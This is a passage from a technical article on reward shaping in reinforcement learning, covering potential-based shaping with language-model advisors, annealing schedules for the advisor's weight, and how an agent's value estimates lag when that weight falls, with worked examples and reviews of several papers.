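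The agent still gets early guidance. Stepping to the door from a corridor with a potential of 0 earns it 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, even if it has never gone through the door. If it then walks back, it loses 2 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the round trip earns nothing. With shaping of this form, Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent could not have gained from riding in circles.

### A language model's scores as the potential

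The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. If the advisor gave the door a potential of −100, going through would be worth 110 and staying would be worth 100, so the gap would still be 10. A language model's scores can therefore serve as the potential even when many of them are wrong.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, August 2026) makes this argument explicitly. A language model breaks a written task into subgoals. In response to a second prompt containing the current subgoal and a description of the state, the model rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing that subgoal. The potential is this score times a constant. Because the score is bounded, the cancellation proof applies, so a bad score can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policy. The paper contrasts this with Text2Reward and Eureka, whose reward programs have no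 such guarantee.

Their only experimental evidence is a check of the theorem on a small problem with three states and two actions, where moving forward twice gives a reward of 1 and staying gives −0.1. They compared all four deterministic policies under four sets of potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. Moving forward both times was optimal in every case. This confirms the algebra on one example, but no language model supplied the potentials.

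They also trained agents on a 6×6 version of DoorKey, with three runs of 30,000 steps for each method. Ordinary PPO succeeded 28.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for agents that also received the language model's subgoals. But they switched off the potential in these runs because scoring states would have needed about two model calls per step, which would have taken weeks on their processors. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether language-model potentials help. There was also a problem with the subgoals. The model wrote ones such as "Turn left to face east again", but the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". It never registered a completed subgoal, so the agents kept the first one throughout.

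### When the terms stop cancelling

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code, such as the potential at the end of an episode. Suppose a trapdoor beside the door also ends the episode, with a task reward of 0, and the advisor mistakenly gives the pit below it a potential of 12. Falling in then earns 0.9 × 12 − 2 = 8.8, more than the 8 for going through the door. If the program sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, falling in earns −2 and the mistake does no harm.

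Hounwanou and colleagues' check appears to break this rule. They set the potential to 1 everywhere and report that the best policy's value falls from 0.90 to 0.71. If the final state had a potential of zero, the value would fall by the full starting potential, to −0.10. The reported value matches 0.90 − 1 + 0.9² × 1, which means the final state kept its potential of 1. The optimal policy did not change because the episode could end in only one way, and reaching that end was already the best outcome.

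The scores must also be stable. If the advisor scores the door at 2 when the agent arrives from the corridor and at 1 when it leaves again, the agent gains 1.8 and then loses only 0.9 after discounting. Such fluctuations cancel on average if they are random, but if the prompt includes the direction the agent came from and this affects the score, the agent can learn to collect the difference repeatedly. Reusing stored scores prevents this only if each score depends on the state alone.

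Changing the subgoal has a similar effect. In Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm, the reward for a step uses the old subgoal in both terms. Suppose the agent picks up the key and reaches a state that scores 1 for "pick up the key". The reward for that step adds this score, discounted by γ. The reward for the next step subtracts the same state's score under the new subgoal, "unlock the door", which might be only 0.2. With γ at 0.9 and a constant of 1, the agent keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. A small bonus for completing a subgoal may well be useful, but it is not potential-based, and the proof does not cover it. The scores would cancel again if the algorithm used the new subgoal for the state the agent arrives in.

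The potential itself may change during training, for instance when developers retrain the network that produces it. According to Behboudian and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can survive this if the reward uses the potential at the time of each visit:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The reward added when the agent enters a state then equals the reward subtracted when it leaves, even if the state has a different potential on a later visit.

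Annealing the weight β also changes the potential, since β times Φ is itself a potential. If β falls during an episode, the agent gains a state's potential at the old weight and loses it at the new, lower one. The difference is about a millionth of the potential per step when β falls from 1 to 0 over a million steps. Keeping β fixed within each episode removes this difference.

### Potentials built from images

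*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tests a learned potential on simulated robot arms. The agent first explores without guidance while the system saves camera images. The system then prompts a small vision-language model to choose which image in each random pair is closer to the written goal. It trains a network on these choices to score each image, using the same kind of loss as Motif. The potential is this score mapped to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is zero. Because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the cap of 0.9 ensures that the total reward for the step into the goal is always positive, even if the program sets the goal's potential to zero.

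As the agent reaches new places, the system labels more images and retrains the network. The learning algorithm reuses old experience, so after each retraining the system also recomputes the shaping rewards stored with that experience. Otherwise the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new potentials whose terms would not cancel.

Müller and Kudenko compared four methods on seven tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five runs each. One method used the task reward alone, and another used a dense reward written by people. A third, based on an earlier system called RL-VLM-F, added the learned score itself to the task reward. The fourth was their potential-based version.

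The comparison between the score and the potential is the most useful because both rely on the same kind of labels. Adding the score directly worked about as well as using the potential for opening a window and opening the microwave, but it interfered with learning to press the button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. The potential-based agents learned faster than those with only the task reward on all five tasks, and they overtook the agents with the hand-written reward on the button task.

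The labels were poor. On test images, the models chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. For opening a drawer and opening a door, the labels were no better than chance. On those two tasks, the potential gave only a slight improvement over the task reward, and the direct score did worse than no advice. The models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and larger ones might label more accurately, but the results fit the theory well.

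### Potentials built from rankings and stages

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) also learns a score from comparisons and rewards the agent for the change in score from one state to the next. Lin aimed to make uncertain judgements harmless. The system can send the language model the same comparison between states A and B several times. If the model picks B in 80% of its answers, training pushes B's score about 1.4 above A's. At 60% the difference is about 0.4, and at 50% it is zero, so the agent earns no reward for moving between the two states.

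Lin tested this in grid worlds with zero, one or two locked doors. In the hardest world, GPT-4 ranked 99% of state pairs correctly, Llama-3 70B 90%, Mixtral 60% and Llama-3 8B 58%. With one answer per pair, rewards from the two stronger models trained agents successfully. Rewards from the two weaker models failed in both worlds with locked doors.

Collecting several labels for each pair improved learning. With simulated errors, labels that were only 60% accurate produced almost optimal agents once each pair had ten labels. If errors are independent, the majority of ten such labels is right 63% of the time, tied 20% and wrong 17%, so voting turns many mistakes into correct rankings or ties. A real model may repeat the same mistake every time, but five labels per pair from Mixtral still led to faster learning and higher final rewards than one label on all four tasks where Lin tried it. These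 comparisons used three runs for the simulated errors and five for Mixtral.

Although Lin describes these rewards as potential-based, the 1999 theorem does not cover them. The score differences replace the task reward, so there is no separate task whose optimal policy they could preserve. They also omit the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9, moving from a state with a score of 0 to one with a score of 1 and back gives discounted rewards of +1 and −0.9, a net gain of 0.1 for each round trip. This may be one reason Lin found that the method needed a per-step penalty or a similar correction to prevent reward hacking.

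Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, use stages instead of comparisons. A language model lists subgoals in order and supplies a function that assigns each state to a stage k, numbered from 1. At step t of an episode of at most T steps, the potential is −(t/T) × (1/k). It falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage. The agents learn offline, using only 1,000 recorded runs.

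In a simple U-shaped maze, the resulting agents succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 24% for the same learning algorithm without shaping. In a larger maze the rates were 55% and 17%, though an agent that imitated the recorded runs did slightly better there, at 58%. The method does not strictly meet the conditions of the theorem, because the potential does not return to zero when the agent reaches the goal. This leaves a small penalty that grows with the time taken. The penalty probably did little harm in these mazes, since discounting already makes a quick success worth more than a slow one.

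### Why advice about actions is harder

A potential assigns a value to each state, but people and language models often give advice about actions, such as "push the door". Wiewiora and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on both the state and the action, Φ(s, a). The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s, a). Because this sum differs between actions, it can change their ranking. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates before it chooses an action.

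In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to accept any advice at all. They called it dynamic potential-based advice. It takes an arbitrary advisor reward and learns a potential to match it. The potential is a value estimate for the negative of the advisor reward, so that, once learned, it satisfies:

Φ(s, a) = −(advisor reward) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advisor reward, so the shaping reproduces the original advice in the form of a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the potential started at zero, the agent could choose actions using its own estimates without correction, and its optimal policy would be the same as without the advice.

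The door example shows that this is not true. With β at 1, the advisor gives a reward of 2 for staying and 0 for going through. The learned potential for staying settles at −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, and the potential for going through settles at 0. Each step of staying then gives a reward of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2, the same as the advisor's original reward. The agent again compares 20 for staying with 10 for going through, and it stays.

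Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The sum in the original proof left a remainder of −Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training, which is zero by design. When they repeated the sum for an action at a later time t, the remainder was −Φₜ(s, a), the potential at that time. The two are equal only for the first action the agent ever takes. Adding the current potential back corrects the ranking. In the door example, staying is then worth 20 − 20 = 0 and going through is worth 10.

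An experiment on a 2×2 grid confirmed that the original method was flawed. The advisor rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not learn the optimal policy, even with more random exploration, but agents using the corrected method did. The original experiments had not revealed the flaw because they used only helpful advice, so following the advisor and solving the task led to much the same behaviour.

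With helpful advice on the same grid, the corrected agents unexpectedly learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Positive advice makes the potential more and more negative as it is learned. The agent's value estimates reflect older, less negative potentials from its past rewards, but the correction adds the latest one, which lowers the values of the recommended actions too much and discourages the agent from choosing them. Behboudian and colleagues therefore developed policy invariant explicit shaping, a method that fades out the advice.

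### Whether potentials make annealing unnecessary

If a potential-based reward preserves the optimal policy at every weight, there seems to be no reason to lower the weight. A closer look at Sarsa strengthens this argument. Let Q′ be the estimates of an agent that trains with shaping, and define Q(s, a) = Q′(s, a) + Φ(s). The shaped agent's prediction error is:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

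The right-hand side is the prediction error of an agent that trains without shaping and has the estimates Q. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and receives the shaping reward therefore makes the same corrections as one that starts with estimates of Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Both agents rank the actions in each state the same way. For agents that keep their estimates in a table, the potential works like an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites, without any annealing.

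But the guess can still be bad. Suppose the advisor rates the second room in DoorKey far below the first. The agent receives a large penalty for entering and recovers the lost reward only when it leaves or reaches the goal. The best policy is the same as before, but an agent that has experienced only the penalty may avoid the room for a long time. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Training runs are finite, so an agent may still have a poor policy when training ends.

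Müller and Kudenko measured how the accuracy of the advice affects learning. On the door-opening task, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct labels a chosen proportion of the time, and ran each setting 20 times. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning, and more accurate labels helped more. When most labels were wrong, agents tended to do worse than unshaped agents early in training but eventually did better, even when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading rewards made the agents explore more. This benefit may not carry over to tasks where mistakes are harder to undo.

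The theorem also applies only to the exact sum of rewards, so common adjustments can void its guarantee. For example, some developers clip negative rewards to zero. The agent would then collect 1.8 each time it reached the door from the corridor and lose nothing for walking back, so it could again accumulate reward by going back and forth.

The greater limitation is that much advice does not take the form of a potential. Motif rewards messages such as "You kill the newt!", which describe events. A potential could represent such events if the state recorded which messages had appeared, but the agent would lose the accumulated potential at the end of the episode. That loss is acceptable if the advisor is only meant to guide exploration, but not if the developer wants the agent to keep earning the reward for as long as its weight is above zero. Image-similarity rewards and most generated reward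 programs also give reward for being in a state or taking an action. A developer must either convert them into potentials or remove them by the end of training to make them safe.

Even a correct potential may be worth removing to save computation. In Hounwanou and colleagues' design, the language model would have to run throughout training, while annealing would let the developer switch it off early. Removing a potential still affects the learner, because its value estimates must shift by Φ(s) in every state. In the door example, the value of going through would rise from 8 to 10, and the value of staying from −2 to 0.

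### Setting the value estimates directly

If a potential acts like an initial guess, the advisor could supply the guess directly. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) does this by having GPT-4o write a program that lists example pairs of states and actions, with a suggested value for each pair. The value is positive if the action should help and zero or negative otherwise. In a drawer-opening task, for instance, moving the robot arm away from the drawer would get a low value.

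The agent explores for 5,000 steps before it receives the advice. Training then pushes its value network towards the suggested numbers, and its policy towards the recommended actions and away from the others. After that, the agent learns from the task reward alone. The advice can refer to actions, unlike an ordinary potential. The advisor never affects the reward, so there is no advisor weight to anneal.

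Wu argues that this preserves optimality because later updates will correct any wrong values. The proof concerns the best policy for the experience the agent has collected, but it does not show that the agent will collect the right experience. An agent that starts with a very low value for a good action may rarely try it.

In Wu's own experiments, Q-shaping improved on the best of four standard algorithms by an average of 16.87% over 20 simulated control tasks. The main measure was the number of steps needed to reach 80% of peak performance. On four robot-arm tasks, Q-shaping's peak performance was on average 253.80% higher than that of the better of Text2Reward and Eureka, with gains on individual tasks ranging from 39% to 406%. Several of Wu's choices may have favoured Q-shaping. Eureka had one round of reward writing instead of its usual five. Wu also started 20 Q-shaping agents for each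 task and kept the 10 that did best after 10,000 further steps, but describes no such selection for the other methods.

Q-shaping kept most of its improvement over ordinary training without the selection. When Wu removed the selection, agents took 365,000 steps instead of 215,000 to reach the target on the window-closing task, but only slightly longer on the other three tasks. With neither the selection nor the advice, the same learning algorithm needed about 760,000 steps on the window task and failed to reach the target within a million steps on the other three.

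## How the advisor's weight is reduced to zero

Most advisor rewards are not potential-based, so they can change which behaviour gets the most reward while their weight β is above zero. Developers have four reasons to reduce β to zero before training ends.

The advisor's weight, β, is reduced to zero mainly so that the agent finishes training on the reward people will judge it by. Once β is zero, the advisor's mistakes no longer affect which policy is best, whatever form the advisor reward took.

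The agent should also be able to surpass its advisor. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) point out in *MIRA* that a language model cannot act in the environment or gather feedback from it, and that its answers can be wrong or change with the wording of the prompt. An agent that finds a better route than its advisor would recommend may lose advisor reward for taking it.

Queries also take time and money. Once β reaches 0, the developer can switch the language model off. This saves little if a small network or a program already computes the reward, as in Motif and Eureka.

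The agent should work when the advisor is unavailable. This matters most when the advisor influences the agent's choice of actions, because the agent may never have learned to act alone.

### Robots that learned to stand in the middle

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) showed in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* what can happen when an extra reward is not annealed. Their extra reward was made by hand, without a language model. Simulated robots, some four-legged and some humanoid, learned one-on-one games using PPO. In sumo, a robot wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. At the end of the match, the winner receives 1,000 and the loser −1,000. If they draw, both receive −1,000.

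A humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps, so it has almost no chance of winning. The researchers therefore added what they called an exploration reward, which the robot received at every step. In sumo, a humanoid got 5 for staying upright, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small costs for effort and impacts. They combined the two rewards like this:

reward = α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × competition reward

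The factor α fell linearly to zero over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 rounds for a penalty-shootout game. Each round used 409,600 steps, so 500 rounds took about 205 million steps. The decline typically took up 10% to 15% of training, and the robots spent the rest on the competition reward alone. The weight on the task reward grows as the weight on the extra reward shrinks, whereas in the usual sum the task reward always counts in full.

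For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other robots on the sum of both rewards from start to finish. They then had the two groups play each other, 800 games at each of several points in training. The robots trained with annealing won clearly at both sumo and the shootout. Without annealing, sumo robots learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend. Kickers trained this way carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, so the other group's goalkeepers could easily beat them.

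The size of the rewards helps explain this. The discount factor was 0.995, so a reward of 5 per step for ever would be worth 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. Real matches end, which lowers the total, but winning ends the match and stops the per-step rewards. The penalty for a draw comes late, so discounting reduces it. A humanoid standing safely in the centre therefore had little reason to attack.

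The robots still needed the exploration reward, because without it they were unable to discover how to win. They learned to stand and move from that reward, then learned through competition to block, dodge and charge, which the exploration reward did not cover.

### Fixed schedules

Bansal and colleagues used a fixed schedule, which depends only on how much training the agent has had. Let β₀ be the starting weight and n the number of episodes so far. Three simple schedules are:

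- Linear: β = β₀ × (1 − n/N), reaching zero at episode N.
- Exponential: β = β₀ × dᵏ after k equal intervals, where d is between 0 and 1.
- Hard stop: β = β₀ until episode N, and 0 afterwards.

The training loop is the same for all three:

```
β = starting weight
for n = 1 to total number of episodes:
    for each step of the episode:
        choose an action and observe the task reward
        reward = task reward
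        if β > 0:
            reward = reward + β × advisor reward
        store the step and its reward
    update the policy
    β = schedule(n)
```

In the example of the agent beside a door, with a discount factor of 0.9, staying there earns more than going through whenever β exceeds 0.5. If β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, it reaches 0.5 at episode 500. If β starts at 1 and falls by 25% per interval, it drops to 0.75, 0.56 and then 0.42, so the third cut removes the incentive to stay. A hard stop removes that incentive whenever the developer chooses.

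With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is only 0.05, and the bad incentive lasts much longer. The table gives the episode at which β reaches or passes each threshold.

| Schedule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear over 1,000 episodes | 500 | 950 |
| 25% cut every 100 episodes | 300 | 1,100 |
| Hard stop after 500 episodes | 500 | 500 |

If the linear schedule ended with the last episode of training, an agent with the lower threshold would have only 50 episodes to unlearn its old behaviour after going through the door became the better choice. Training should therefore continue well after β reaches zero, as it did for Bansal and colleagues' robots.

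The exponential schedule lowers the weight fastest at the start but never brings it to zero. After 17 cuts of 25%, β is still about 0.0075. This is harmless in the door example but might not be in a task with a smaller reward or a longer horizon. To ensure that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone, the developer has to set β to zero at some point.

### Fading advice out of the agent's choices

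Behboudian and colleagues anneal the advice without adding it to the reward. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent keeps two sets of value estimates. It learns one set, Q(s, a), from the task reward alone. It learns the other, which can be written W(s, a), as if the advice were the only reward. It then chooses the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + ξW(s, a)

The factor ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching zero after C episodes. From then on, the agent chooses actions using Q alone.

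Using Q + ξW is closely related to adding the advice to the reward. Under a fixed policy, the value of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their separate values, so Q + ξW is the estimate that Sarsa would eventually learn if the reward were the task reward plus ξ times the advice. An agent that has settled into staying beside the door would estimate 0 + 20ξ for staying and 10 for going through, so it would keep staying until ξ fell to 0.5.

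An agent trained on the total reward learns a single set of estimates that includes the advice, so it must relearn them whenever the advisor's weight, ξ, changes. An agent with separate estimates for the task and the advice only has to combine them in new proportions. But Q, the task estimate, can still be inaccurate when ξ reaches zero, because the advice influenced which actions the agent tried. If the advice kept the agent away from part of the environment, Q will be based on little data from that part.

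Behboudian and colleagues first tested the method on the 2×2 grid they had used to test dynamic potential-based advice. They tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 for C and reported the best value, which was 50 with good advice and 5 with bad advice. Agents with bad advice still found the optimal policy. Good advice helped only a little, because agents without advice also solved this tiny task within a few episodes.

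Good advice made a larger difference on two harder tasks. The best value of C was 100 for a 20×20 grid and 200 for balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The two best values on the small grid were the largest and smallest the researchers tried, so values outside this range might have worked even better. More importantly, the researchers already knew which advice was good, and they chose C after comparing the results. A developer who wants to train an agent once has neither advantage. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) make this criticism of the method, which they had both helped to develop, in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. If the weight falls too slowly, the agent wastes episodes on bad advice, and if it falls too quickly, the agent loses good advice that it could still use.

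Any fixed schedule could easily be too slow for one task and too fast for another, because a language model's advice is hard to judge in advance. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, the accuracy of the models' labels varied widely between tasks. Bansal and colleagues faced less uncertainty, because they could be fairly confident that a robot has to stand before it can wrestle.

### Lowering the weight as the agent improves

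An adaptive schedule sets the weight using measurements taken during training. The simplest kind lowers it as the agent's performance improves.

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, did this in a game in which two teams of two players try to blow each other up with bombs. A game can last 800 steps, and the players learn whether they have won only at the end. The researchers gave their agents a hand-made reward for exploring the board, and combined it with the game reward using Bansal and colleagues' formula. But they replaced the linear schedule with:

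α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

Here x is the average number of opponents who die per game, from 0 to 2. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. α is 1 when no opponents die, and falls to about 0.46 at x = 0.5, 0.17 at x = 1, and 0.02 at x = 2.

The agents trained against three kinds of opponent in turn. The first stood still, the second moved but placed no bombs, and the third moved and placed bombs. An agent advanced to the next kind when it won 55% of its games. After about 5 million steps, the agent met the moving opponents and its performance dropped. The formula then raised α again, which encouraged the agent to explore and place more bombs. The agent later beat the second kind of opponent and then trained against the third.

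An agent with a linear schedule also passed the first phase after about 5 million steps. But when its performance dropped in the second phase, its exploration reward kept shrinking, and it never reached the third. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the schedule could have improved the agent's results. The comparison shows the advantage of a weight that can rise again when the task gets harder, but not that every linear schedule would fail here.

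In Pommerman, players sometimes blow themselves up. If the measurement x includes those deaths, the advisor's weight α can fall even though the agent has learned nothing.

*LaGEA* applies a similar idea to robot arms. After each attempt, a vision-language model writes a short, structured diagnosis of what went wrong. The system converts this into an advisor reward between −1 and 1 for each step. The task reward is −1 until the robot succeeds and 1 when it does, and the system adds the advisor reward only on steps where the task reward is −1. It sets the weight, ρ, as follows:

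P = max(recent success rate, (share of steps that made progress)²)

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min) × (1 − P)

Suppose ρ_min is 0.1 and ρ_max is 0.5. If an agent succeeds in 60% of recent attempts and half its steps make progress, P is the larger of 0.6 and 0.25, so ρ is 0.26. The system measures progress by comparing camera images with the goal, using the same learned embeddings that produce the advisor reward, so the advisor's weight depends partly on its own measurements.

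The advisor's weight never reaches zero. Even if the agent always succeeds, ρ stays at ρ_min on every step before success, so the advisor still has a small influence and the agent never trains on the task reward alone.

The researchers tested the adaptive weight by replacing it with a fixed one on six tasks, with three runs each. Average success was 80.0%, compared with 98.9% for the full system on the same tasks. The whole difference came from two tasks. Success at pressing a button fell from 93% to 13%, and success at pushing an object fell from 100% to 67%.

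The button result is weak evidence about the schedule in particular, because success on that task fell to between 10% and 33% whenever the researchers removed any major part of the system, such as the method for selecting important video frames. The adaptive weight seems to help, but three runs per task are too few to measure by how much. When the researchers kept the adaptive weight but removed the advisor reward it multiplies, average success was only about 22%.

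Weights that depend on performance can also keep the agent from improving. Both of these rules keep the advisor's weight high when the agent fails, but the advice may be causing the failure. Suppose the weight beside the door is 1 minus the agent's success rate. An agent that stays there for the advisor reward never succeeds, so the weight remains at 1 and staying remains the better choice. A linear schedule would have removed the incentive by episode 500.

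The trap could be worse in Huynh and colleagues' formula, because the game reward has a weight of zero until at least one opponent dies. A deadline for removing the extra reward provides some protection. Huynh and colleagues in effect had one, since they removed the exploration reward after the third kind of opponent. From then on, their agents trained against each other on the game reward alone.

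### Testing the advice against the task

Satsangi and Behboudian avoid the trap by comparing how well the agent does with and without the advice. They treat the comparison as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. As in the earlier method, the agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. At the start of each episode, the system chooses which set to follow, and the payoff is the total task reward from that episode.

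The ε-greedy rule follows whichever option has the higher average return so far and occasionally tries the other at random. It can settle on the advice too early, because the advice may produce moderate results from the first episode, while the agent's own policy starts badly and improves with practice.

A simple simulation tested this with two options. One gave a constant average reward of 0.5. The other's reward started near zero and rose by 0.01 each time the system chose it, up to a maximum of 0.95 in one version. The second option needs about 100 tries before its average reward over all tries so far reaches 0.5. A rule that tries it in 5% of episodes would need about 2,000 episodes, but the simulation lasted only 1,000. As expected, ε-greedy preferred the constant option.

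Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules that allow for improvement:

- The lazy rule chooses between the options at random, with equal probability, until the advice has the lower average payoff. It then drops the advice permanently.
- The racing rule also chooses at random, but uses small neural networks to predict future payoffs. It drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate for the advice is below a cautious estimate for the agent's own policy.
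- The upper-confidence rule makes similar predictions and chooses the option with the higher optimistic estimate.

None of these rules drops the agent's own policy. The networks can only predict payoffs that stay the same or rise with practice, so a few bad episodes do not make them predict a decline.

The researchers tested the rules on a 20×20 grid with a reward of 100 at the far corner and a penalty of 0.1 per step. A nearer corner gave a reward of 5 and ended the episode. After step penalties, reaching the far corner earned about 96 and reaching the near one about 3. One advisor always recommended moving east, which led to the near corner.

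This advice was misleading, but an untrained agent that followed it would soon receive some reward. With ε-greedy, the agent kept following the advice. With the upper-confidence rule, the agent found the far corner almost as quickly as an agent without advice. The racing rule also led the agent there but took longer to drop the advice.

When the advice pointed towards the far corner, all three rules sped up learning. When it pointed in the opposite direction, the lazy rule dropped it at once, while the other two lost some time. In a pole-balancing task with advice from an agent that had nearly finished training, the upper-confidence rule was the fastest because it followed the advice more often than the other two, which use even perfect advice in only half of the episodes.

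In the door example, an agent that follows the advice stays and earns a task reward of 0. As soon as the agent's own policy goes through the door once, its average reward is higher, and the lazy rule drops the advice. But this requires at least one success, and in a task like DoorKey, both options might earn nothing for thousands of episodes, so the comparison would favor neither.

The predictions also assume that practice with one option does not affect the other. This is not strictly true, because the agent can learn about the task while following advice. None of the advice in these experiments came from a language model.

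### Relying on the advisor only when it is certain

An advisor may be more reliable in some states than in others. The rules described so far set one weight for a whole episode or training period, although LaGEA's weight also varies with the task reward. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, instead adjust the advisor's influence at every step. Their advisor is BERT, an early language model, which they trained to predict the best action in small puzzles similar to DoorKey. Its predictions were 90% accurate on the larger of two grids.

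To estimate the advisor's uncertainty, the system runs it several times on the same description, randomly switching off 10% of its units each time. It averages the resulting action probabilities and calculates their entropy, H. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one action and high when the probabilities are similar. The system then mixes the advisor's probabilities with the agent's:

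probability = (1 − H) × advisor's probability + H × agent's probability

If H is 0.2, the advisor's probabilities get 80% of the weight. This method changes how the agent chooses actions but not the reward.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison compared the uncertainty method with a linear schedule that reduced the advisor's share from 1 to 0 over 3,040 episodes. They measured the area under the reward curve, which adds up average reward over training. The uncertainty method scored 4,319, the linear schedule 2,978 and an agent without an advisor 938. Each score came from one run, and all runs used the same random seed.

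The comparison favours methods that keep the advisor. The uncertainty method never removes it, so a confident advisor still controls most of the agent's actions in the last episode. With the linear schedule, rewards fell as the advisor's share fell, which suggests that the agent had not learned to act well alone. The uncertainty method may have the same problem, but testing for it would have required removing the advisor at the end. An agent that still needs BERT to choose its actions does not meet two of the original aims of annealing, which were to stop spending resources on queries and to work without the advisor.

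The advisor can also be confident and wrong. When its advice was incorrect, H was above 0.5 in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% the wrong advice got at least half the weight. Running the model several times per decision made little difference to learning. With a single run, the area under the curve was 4,240, less than 2% lower than with several runs.

### Fading guidance out of the policy update

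Nourzad and Joe-Wong's system applies the guidance at a later point, when PPO updates the policy. PPO uses a number called the advantage, A, which measures how much better an action was than the average action in the same state. Early in a sparse-reward task, advantages are close to zero or mostly noise. The system adds a second number, the utility U:

adjusted advantage = ηA + ξU

During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, and ξ is always smaller than η. Suppose that early on A is 0, U is 0.6, η is 0.8 and ξ is 0.4. The adjusted advantage is 0.24, so PPO makes the action more likely even though the agent has received no reward. If U is still 0.6 later in training, but η is 1, ξ is 0.02 and A is −0.3, the adjusted advantage is −0.288, and the update depends almost entirely on the agent's own experience.

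The utility comes from a stored collection of subgoals and short sequences of actions. A language model supplies the first entries before training. When the agent reaches a subgoal with a higher estimated reward than a stored sequence, the system saves the agent's version. For each step the agent takes, the system looks for a similar stored step and calculates:

U = confidence × estimated reward × match between goals × similarity of the steps

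Steps with no match get a utility of zero. If the utility stays close to zero for several episodes in a row, the system queries the language model again. The system rejects new suggestions if the model assigned them a low probability or gave inconsistent answers to repeated queries.

Keeping the guidance out of the reward means that the value estimates reflect only the task reward, so the agent has no advisor bonus to unlearn as ξ falls. The guidance also does not accumulate from step to step. In the door example, the advisor's rewards for staying added up to 20. If staying instead has a utility of 2, then for an agent that always stays, going through the door has an adjusted advantage of 10η, while staying has 2ξ. Going through is better at every permitted weight, because ξ is smaller than η.

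The guidance can still cause delays. Once the agent usually goes through the door, staying one more step reduces its task reward by only 1. A utility of 2 outweighs this loss whenever ξ is more than half of η.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that the utility keeps policy updates from vanishing when the ordinary advantages are close to zero. They also show that the method keeps PPO's usual long-run properties as ξ goes to zero. These properties do not guarantee the best policy, since PPO alone can settle on a poor one. In their experiments, the system needed less experience to learn than standard reinforcement learning. It reached returns similar to those of methods that query a language model continually, with far fewer queries during training.

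The language model's influence also fades within the stored collection. The agent's better sequences replace the model's suggestions, and the system deletes entries unused for a set number of episodes. Some bad suggestions can therefore disappear before ξ reaches zero.

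## What happens in the learner as the weight falls

Lowering the advisor weight β changes the reward function while the agent is still learning. The agent learned its policy and value estimates from rewards with a larger β, and it keeps them until further training corrects them. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) makes this point about a bonus that agents earn for favouring the actions from their own best episodes. The bonus falls linearly to zero, but this does not undo the updates the agent made while earning it.

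### Value estimates lag

Consider again the agent beside the door, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going through gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while staying gives 2β per step. After long training at β = 1, the agent's estimate for staying is 20. If the developer now cuts β to 0, staying is worth nothing, but the estimate is still 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next time the agent stays it makes this correction:

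new estimate = 20 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20) = 19.8

Each update shrinks the estimate by 1%, so it takes 69 updates to fall below 10, the value of going through.

The estimate falls slowly because each update relies partly on the estimate itself. The agent receives no reward for staying, but it still predicts 20 for the next step, so it moves the estimate towards 18 instead of 0. In general, each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. With γ at 0.99, the estimate for staying starts at 200 and shrinks by only 0.1% per update, so it needs 2,995 updates to fall below 10.

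These figures are for an agent that already knows going through is worth 10. If the agent has never gone through and its estimate for that action is 0, its estimate for staying keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will stay for ever, even though the advisor reward has gone.

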